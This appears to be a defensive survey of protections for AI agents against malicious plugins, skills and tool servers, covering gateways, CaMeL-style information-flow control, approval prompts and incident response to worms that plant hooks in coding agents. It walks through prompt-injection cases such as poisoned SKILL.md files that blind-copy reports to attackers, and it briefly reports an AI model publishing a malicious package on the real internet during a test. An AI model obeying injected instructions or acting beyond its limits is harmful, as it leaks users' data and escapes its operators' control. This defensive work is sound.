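Gao and colleagues tested a network allow-list on two agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. With the list in place, an unauthorised message got out in 15.8% of malicious runs, down from 27.5%. Three quarters of the attempted attacks still succeeded, because they used addresses already on the list. An allow-list can't distinguish a weekly report from a password file sent to the same address. The researchers deliberately included this difficult case, so the three-quarters figure may overstate the usual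 failure rate.

The list also blocked 5.7% of the harmless runs. A sandbox takes work to run, because somebody has to copy in the files each task needs and approve new addresses. It can also fail. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which OpenClaw, without extra protection, resisted only 17% of attacks that tried to escape its sandbox.

### Separate contexts for separate servers

Tool shadowing works because a model reads every server's descriptions together. A client can prevent this by giving each server its own agent and context, with a coordinating agent passing work between the agents. The currency converter's description then never enters the context of the agent that sends email, so it can't directly change who receives the report.

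Dividing the tools among several agents has little effect on how many tasks they complete. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) splits the tools in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, among specialised agents. Five models completed an average of 71.7% of the harmless tasks this way, compared with 71.0% when one agent had all the tools. However, using more agents requires more calls to the model.

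Separation is weak protection by itself because the agents still have to exchange text. An instruction in one agent's data can be passed in a summary to the next agent, which may treat it as part of its orders. In the divided version, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time on average and 36.1% against GPT-4.1.

### Gateways that check each call

A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that checks each call against a policy. It applies fixed rules, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Progent, one such system, limits which tools an agent may call and with which inputs. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in tests by its developers.

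Most such results come from tests against fixed sets of attacks, and earlier defences also looked strong in such tests. Attackers who knew how 12 of those defences worked later got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues therefore repeated the Progent test with an attack designed to defeat it. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the designed attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they used one attack template and a small, weak model.

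Where the gateway sits also matters. One that checks tool calls may see only "run chart.py", even if the script then sends data to a stranger. RuntimeTickets instead checks network traffic as it leaves the agent's container:

1. Before the run, the operator sets the outer limits and the task specifies who should receive what, and how many times.
2. A language model reads the task and the skill, then proposes a "ticket" with the conditions for this task. The ticket can tighten the operator's limits but never loosen them.
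3. The system freezes the ticket. From then on, no language model takes part in the decisions.
4. The gateway checks the recipient, content and number of every outgoing message. It blocks any message that breaks a condition, and holds back any that it can't read.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, no unauthorised message got out and the gateway blocked no harmless run. Agents delivered the requested document in 68.4% of harmless runs with the gateway and 66.7% without it, so the gateway did not noticeably hinder their work.

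These results depend on each task having one known recipient and a document whose format a program can check. The harmless documents were sent unencrypted so that the gateway could read them, while the attacks used encryption, which may have made the attacks easier to stop. The method suits a weekly report much better than an open-ended investigation.

A gateway can also filter tool descriptions before they reach the model, but simple filters miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli tested one that looked for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

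### CaMeL and information-flow control

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines these labels with two language models. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the data. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. For the sales report, the planning model might write this program:

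```
orders  = query_sales("last 7 days")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these orders", orders)
send_email(to="sales-list", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Suppose a customer filling in an order types an instruction to send the data elsewhere. The planning model never sees that instruction. The quarantined model may be fooled into writing a bad summary, but it can't send email or change the recipient.

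The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The summary inherits the orders' label, so if only the sales team may read the orders, a policy can stop the program from emailing the summary to anyone else.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84%. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The planning model has to write its program before any tool returns results, so each tool needs an exact description of its output.

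The design fixes which steps can happen, but data can still influence which of them do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering". If the plan includes emailing the director when sales fall sharply, a customer who enters false cancellations could trigger that email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) identifies a subtler leak. If a program changes a value only when a secret condition is true, an unchanged value reveals that the condition was false, but CaMeL adds no label in that case. Each such leak reveals only a yes or a no, but an attacker who could repeat it would learn more.

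Several successors address particular weaknesses. CaMeLoT adds a step that checks the plan before it runs against rules about the order of events, written in a formal language called temporal logic. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a flaw in systems where one CaMeL agent calls another. In their example, a database agent retrieved job applicants' details, a coordinator summarised them, and a third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the coordinator's message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the details to an outsider.

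The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. On the divided version of AgentDojo, attacks against it succeeded 0% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% for ordinary CaMeL agents. GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero with no defence, so the test can't show much about how well multi-CaMeL protects the strongest models.

The loss of useful work was larger. On a second benchmark, ordinary CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points across the five and 0.85 points for the two strongest. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at writing programs.

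### When the plan comes from a third-party skill

CaMeL assumes that the planning model reads only trusted text, and Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions as trusted. A poisoned description could therefore influence the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes a system called ACE that avoids this by planning with abstract tools, such as "something that sends email". The planner never sees the names or descriptions of the installed tools. A later step has to match each abstract tool to a real one, and an attacker could try to influence that choice.

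Skills cause a deeper problem because they are meant to supply the plan. Schmotz and colleagues argue that defences like CaMeL fail for skills because they derive the agent's actions from a trusted source such as the user's request. If the planning model reads SKILL.md, a malicious step can become part of the program, and the interpreter will run it. If only the quarantined model reads it, the skill can't direct any tools and is nearly useless.

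The labels still give some protection in the first case. Suppose SKILL.md contains an instruction to blind-copy the report to an outside address. The planning model may add the address to the program, but the interpreter will block the email if the company's policy limits the sales figures to the sales team. This works only if the policy and labels come from the company, not the skill. The labels won't stop a skill that leaves out bad figures, because the report still goes to the right people.

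For a repeated task, the company can review the plan as well as the skill. The planning model writes the program once, somebody checks its few lines, and the agent runs the saved version every Monday. A change to SKILL.md then has no effect until someone approves a new program. This loses much of the flexibility that makes skills attractive, but a weekly report needs little of it.

### Who can apply each measure

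*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, April 2026) sorts 49 attacks on MCP systems by who could first stop them and who could limit the damage if that failed. For example, a registry is the first defence against a rug pull, but it can check only the version submitted to it. The application that runs the agent is the fallback because it can observe how the tool behaves later.

The study has separate categories for the application, its connection software and the network. The table below combines them into the parties that the analyst would recognise, and adds the measures from this section:

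| Party | What it can apply | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Screening, checks on publishers' names, removal | Control what a remote server does after listing |
| Server | Checks on the user's rights, isolation between its tools | Protect anyone if its owner is the attacker |
| Client | Per-item permissions, separate contexts, data labels, approval prompts | Know which data the company considers private |
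| Operator | Short-lived credentials, sandbox, gateway, policies | Change how the model treats a tool description |
| Model developer | Training on the ranking of instructions | Guarantee that the model obeys it |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compared 13 defence products with their list of attacks. ToolHive addressed every attack they assigned to registries. No product addressed more than 38% of those assigned to the application, and ten of the 13 addressed none of the network attacks. They judged each product by its design and did not test it, so these figures can reveal gaps in coverage but not how well the products work. The gap at the application is the most worrying because that is where the model's decisions turn into actions.

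### What a poisoned weekly-report plugin could still reach

If every part of the analyst's plugin turned malicious, including the remote server, and nothing limited it, the plugin could access sales figures, personnel records, private files on her laptop, and information from her other tools. It could also email the sales list, email anyone else in her name, send data to the developer's server or elsewhere on the internet, and run programs or change files on her laptop.

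Each row below adds a measure to those above it:

| Measure added | Data still in reach | Actions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Per-item permissions and short-lived credentials | 3: sales figures, laptop files, other tools' data | 4: all except emailing other people |
| Sandbox | 2: sales figures, other tools' data | 2: emailing the sales list, sending data to the developer's server |
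| Separate context | 1: sales figures | 2: the same |
| Gateway | 1: sales figures | 2: the same, but only one report and the expected queries |
| Information-flow control | 1: sales figures | 2: the same |
| Company runs the server in its own sandbox | 1: sales figures | 1: emailing the sales list |

The first reduction assumes that no password saved on the laptop opens the personnel system or her mailbox. If one does, both stay within reach until the sandbox hides that password.

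Information-flow control doesn't change the count because the other measures already determine which data is shared and who receives it. It would help more if the same task also used personnel records. A strict label on the sales figures would stop the plugin from working, since the developer's server has to handle them.

That server is the largest remaining danger because the company can't control what it does with the figures. Running it in-house removes that danger, but a poisoned version could still send the sales team false figures, which only someone who knows the business is likely to notice.

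### Approval prompts

Gaire and colleagues say that a person's approval is often the only defence. Approval works well when the person sees exactly what will happen and knows whether it is right. The analyst can easily answer a prompt like "Send this two-page report to an address outside the company?" if she can read the report and the full address. She can't learn much from "Allow the email tool?" or from a request to run a script she hasn't read.

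The client should build the approval prompt from the actual tool call, because the model's own explanation may repeat the attacker's excuse. Cursor's dialog left out the important part of the call, so users had little basis for judging it. Even a complete prompt shows only what the agent sends, so it would not have revealed the recipient that postmark-mcp added.

People who see frequent approval prompts get used to saying yes. In the RuntimeTickets tests, the gateway made 3,009 decisions in 246 runs, or about 12 per run. If the analyst had to make that many decisions every Monday, she would answer more than 600 prompts a year, nearly all of them harmless. By the time a harmful one appeared, she would probably be approving them without reading.

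The company can avoid this by asking for approval only in exceptional cases. The gateway would let the usual report go to the sales list, block anything the company never allows, and ask her about the few cases in between, such as a new colleague on the list. Her approval should cover only that recipient and that report, and expire when the task ends. If she isn't there to answer, the gateway should hold the message until she returns. She would see no approval prompt on most Mondays, so she would have more reason to read one when it appeared.

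## Finding and removing a malicious item after installation

A company that limits what its agents can do may still discover that a plugin it has used for months is malicious. By then the plugin may have stolen passwords and changed files outside its own folder. The company has to stop the damage without destroying the evidence.

### The order of the response

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence.
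2. Copy the logs, the item's files, the agent's settings and the text the agent loaded.
3. Find every machine that has the same version of the item, and disconnect those too.
4. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, working from a clean computer.
5. Remove the item and everything it changed.
6. Check other agents, shared projects and code repositories.
7. Report the item to the registry and its publisher, and tell the people whose data it took.

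The last step can start as soon as a copy of the item is saved, because other people may install it while it is still listed.

Many IT departments would revoke the stolen credentials first, but two attacks in 2026 made that risky. In May a worm (malware that copies itself) called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through 172 ordinary software packages, by VentureBeat's count. It left a program on each developer's machine that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If somebody revoked the token, the program deleted the user's whole home folder, according to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*. A related worm struck the keyv and cacheable packages in August. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that its program ran whatever command the attackers had last supplied, so nobody could predict what revoking a token would do.

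Disconnecting the machine is safe, because the program does nothing when it gets no answer from GitHub. A company that is sure every affected machine is offline can therefore revoke the credentials straight away, provided nobody reconnects a machine before cleaning it. Marinho recommends cleaning the machine before revoking any credentials, which avoids the trap but gives the thief more time to use them.

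Evidence can disappear quickly. The August program deleted itself after 24 hours. An ordinary uninstall can also destroy records. Claude Code's uninstall command deletes a plugin's stored data unless the user adds an option to keep it, according to a command reference on Mintlify.

Infinum, a technology company, began its response to the worm in May by telling all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop programs themselves. It then used its device-management software to search every computer at once for traces of the worm, which was faster and safer than asking people to check their own machines. The search found no infections, so Infinum never had to test the rest of its plan.

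Such a search should look for names, versions and hashes. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* lists 448 malicious package files from a related campaign. None of them had a CVE number, the identifier that many vulnerability scanners rely on. The search also has to cover indirect dependencies. Marinho notes that very few victims of the August worm had installed the infected packages directly. They usually got keyv through eslint, a common tool for checking code.

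### Why deleting the item may not be enough

A malicious skill may need to run only once to have a lasting effect. One skill in Guo and colleagues' collection used its setup script to plant a session-start hook in Claude Code's settings. Deleting the skill's folder would not have removed the hook, because the settings file is stored elsewhere.

The 2026 worms did the same on a much larger scale. According to Tenable, Mini Shai-Hulud and its Miasma variant searched a developer's home folder for the settings files of known AI tools and added a hook to each one they found. Uninstalling the infected package did not remove the hooks, and neither did reinstalling the coding agent, according to Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools*.

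Pillar Security's *Your Agents Answer to Hades* describes a single malicious commit that could start the same malware through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code. The Claude Code, Gemini and VS Code versions used hooks or automatic tasks, but the Cursor version was a plain-language rule telling the agent to run the file, so a search for hooks alone would have missed it. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that the August worm wrote its files to every branch of a project it could reach, so cleaning the main branch was not enough.

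An investigator can also trigger these hooks by opening an infected project in an editor or asking an AI agent to examine it. Reading the files as plain text on an isolated machine is safer.

| What can remain | What it can do later | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks and automatic tasks | Run the attacker's code when a session starts or a folder opens | Settings of every agent and editor, in the home folder and in each project |
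| Altered instruction files | Steer any agent that starts in the folder | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and rules files, on every branch |
| Memories and learned skills | Repeat the attacker's instructions in new sessions | The agent's stored memory |
| Scheduled tasks | Restart the malware or download it again | The operating system's scheduled jobs and background services |
| Changed addresses | Send prompts and data through the attacker's server | The client's model and MCP settings |

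Researchers have found most of these in real attacks. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that created scheduled tasks to stay in contact with the attackers after the user removed the skill. Liu and colleagues found one skill that redirected every call to a Claude model through an attacker's server, and another whose hooks copied the agent's memory at the end of each session.

Memory needs checking because agents can write to it. An OpenClaw agent can create and revise "learned skills", and a malicious item could make the agent save a harmful instruction there. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes a list of recent changes that shows whether the agent or a user made each one. OpenClaw also saves the previous version of a skill, so an operator can restore it.

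A skill's text also stays in the context of open sessions after somebody deletes the file. In OpenClaw's personal skill library, a session that has already selected a skill keeps its copy after the owner removes the skill from the library. The company should therefore end every session that loaded the malicious item.

Claude Code plugins can also be installed in more than one place. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* distinguishes installations for one user from those for everyone working on a project. Project installations are recorded in a shared settings file, so someone has to remove the plugin there too.

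Marinho advises rebuilding any machine known to have run malicious code, because a list of known traces may be incomplete. If complete logs show that a text-only skill never ran a command or changed a file, a rebuild is probably unnecessary.

### Records that separate an injected action from a requested one

Suppose the mail log shows that an agent sent the sales report to an outside address. The email looks the same whether the analyst asked for it or the instruction came from SKILL.md, a tool description or a customer's comment.

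Ordinary system monitoring is little help. When Guo and colleagues ran their malicious skills, a typical code injection left seven matching traces, such as opened files or network connections. Prompt injections left none in the system-call records, so the researchers used a language model to judge whether those attacks had worked. A company therefore also needs to record what its model read:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
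|---|---|
| The user's request and approvals | Did she ask for this or agree to it? |
| Tool definitions as the client loaded them | Did a description contain the instruction? |
| Loaded skills, instruction files and memories | Did the instruction come from one of these? |
| Tool results | Did it arrive in the data? |
| Every call, with all its arguments | What did the agent send, and where? |
| Versions and hashes of all items | Which version was active, and who else has it? |
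| Mail, database and network logs | Did anything happen that the agent's log does not show? |

The client has to save the full text of tool definitions, not just their hashes, when it loads them. A remote server can replace a malicious description with a harmless one the next day, so the description it returns after an incident is weak evidence of what the agent originally read.

The investigator then looks for the first place the outside address appears. If the address is in the new SKILL.md but not in the analyst's request, the skill is the likely source. When several texts could have caused the action, the investigator can repeat the task in a sandbox several times with and without each text. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence here too.

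Comparing logs can also expose a malicious server. An email tool like postmark-mcp adds a recipient after the agent has made its call, so the agent's log shows one recipient and the mail log shows two. But if a remote server copies data on its own machine, no company log will show it, so the company has to assume that everything it sent to that server has leaked.

Even experts may need several kinds of evidence. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two reviewers disagreed about nine skills until they got more evidence, such as recordings of network traffic.

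These records will contain sales figures and perhaps passwords, so the company should limit who can read them and should store them where the agent can't change them. It should keep them for longer than a month or two, because the skills Liu and colleagues found had gone undetected for about three months.

### What a registry can and cannot reach

OpenClaw says ClawHub can hide or delete a listing, block downloads, cancel a publisher's access tokens and ban the account. In *Moderation and Account Safety*, OpenClaw tells signed-in users to report malicious listings through the skill's page. These measures apply to the marketplace or the publisher and do not affect the copy on the analyst's laptop.

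| Action | Effect on new installations | Effect on installed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Delist the item | Stops them from that registry | None |
| Ban the publisher | Stops new releases from that account | None |
| Block a release | The client refuses to install it or update to it | None, unless the owner checks the installed version |
| Publish a warning | Deters people who read it | Helps only if the owner acts on it |
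| Uninstall remotely | None | Removes the item, but not changes it made elsewhere |

OpenClaw users can check an installed skill against ClawHub's current verdict with one command. A company could run it daily, though it reads the latest stored scan rather than starting a new one. Pinned skills need particular attention because, according to OpenClaw's documentation, bulk updates skip them. A pinned malicious version will therefore stay installed even after the publisher releases a clean one.

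Warnings may not reach everyone either. OpenClaw's policy, set out in *Security*, is to publicly disclose a ClawHub security problem if it has harmed users or they need to act, for example when a platform failure lets malicious content reach them. It is unclear whether a malicious skill passing the scanners would count as such a failure.

Remote removal exists mostly for companies managing their own staff. According to Anthropic, people who install a Claude Code plugin from a hosted marketplace get their own copy, but removing the marketplace from a machine also uninstalls its plugins. Anthropic also says that an organisation that turns off Skills in its Claude settings removes the skills and plugins already synced to Claude Code. This is quick, but it removes the harmless ones too.

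Some public marketplaces may also be able to uninstall plugins they no longer list. *source dump of claude code*, an online copy of the program's code, contains a routine that does this if the marketplace has turned it on, though that code may not match the current version.

A malicious item can also remain available elsewhere after its listing is deleted. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that OpenClaw removed malicious skills from ClawHub but left them in its public GitHub backup, which many people copy for their own use.

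### How long malicious items stay available

Registries usually act once they have good evidence. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, the maintainers had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted their paper and later removed or delisted the other ten. These figures don't cover malicious skills that nobody reported or copies people had already installed. A delisted skill may still be available on GitHub, which hosts the files.

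Delays before removal vary enormously:

| Malicious item | How long it was available |
|---|---|
| The 157 skills | About three months before detection |
| ClawHub skill with 22 megabytes of filler | About two months after JFrog exposed it |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 22 days after the attacker added malicious code |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 8 days before Koi reported it |
| Mini Shai-Hulud packages | 12 to 36 hours in most cases |

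Even fast removal can come too late. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recounts a failed security test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on the real internet. The package was available for about an hour but ran on 15 real systems.

The attackers' servers can also stay online after the listings are removed. Unit 42 found that one server from the early ClawHub attacks was still active more than three months after it was exposed. Blocking the server's address on the company's network would protect people who still had an old copy.

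### A poisoned update of the weekly-report plugin

Suppose an attacker takes over the weekly-report developer's account and server, then publishes version 1.1. Claude Code doesn't automatically update plugins from third-party marketplaces by default, but the analyst has turned on automatic updates. Her company has not yet enforced its pins or set up a gateway.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday 22:00 | The attacker publishes version 1.1. |
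| Monday 08:55 | The client installs it at startup, and the analyst reloads her plugins when prompted. |
| Monday 09:10 | The agent follows the new SKILL.md and runs a setup script. The script adds a session-start hook and changes AGENTS.md in the sales team's shared folder. The agent then blind-copies the report to the attacker. |
| Tuesday 09:00 | A new session triggers the hook, which steals the keys saved on the laptop. |
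| Tuesday 10:30 | The IT department notices the outside address in the mail log. |
| Tuesday 10:35 | It disconnects the laptop and tells staff not to delete the plugin or change passwords yet. |
| Tuesday 10:50 | It copies the logs, settings, plugin files and loaded text. |
| Tuesday 11:30 | A central search for the new SKILL.md's hash finds two more laptops, and the department disconnects both. |
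| Tuesday 12:00 | It revokes the database tokens, email access and all keys saved on the three laptops. |
| Tuesday 13:00 | It starts rebuilding the laptops and restores Friday's AGENTS.md. |
| Tuesday 14:30 | It checks everyone who uses the shared folder and finds a fourth laptop, which never had the plugin but whose agent followed the altered AGENTS.md. It repeats the earlier steps there. |
| Tuesday 15:30 | It reports version 1.1 to the marketplace, with the hash and the malicious lines, and phones the developer. |
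| Wednesday 11:00 | The marketplace removes the plugin. |

The hash search could not find the fourth laptop, because only the shared instruction file had affected it. A real attack can spread much further. Trent describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. A coding assistant recommended a poisoned package, and a worm then reached about 100 of the victim's internal repositories.

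The thief could use the keys from the analyst's laptop for up to three hours on Tuesday. The IT department should check the database and other accounts for anything the thief did in that time, including creating new keys or accounts that would still work after the old keys were revoked.

Reinstalling version 1.0 would not make the plugin safe, because that version connects to the same server, which the attacker still controls. The analyst will have to write next Monday's report without the plugin.
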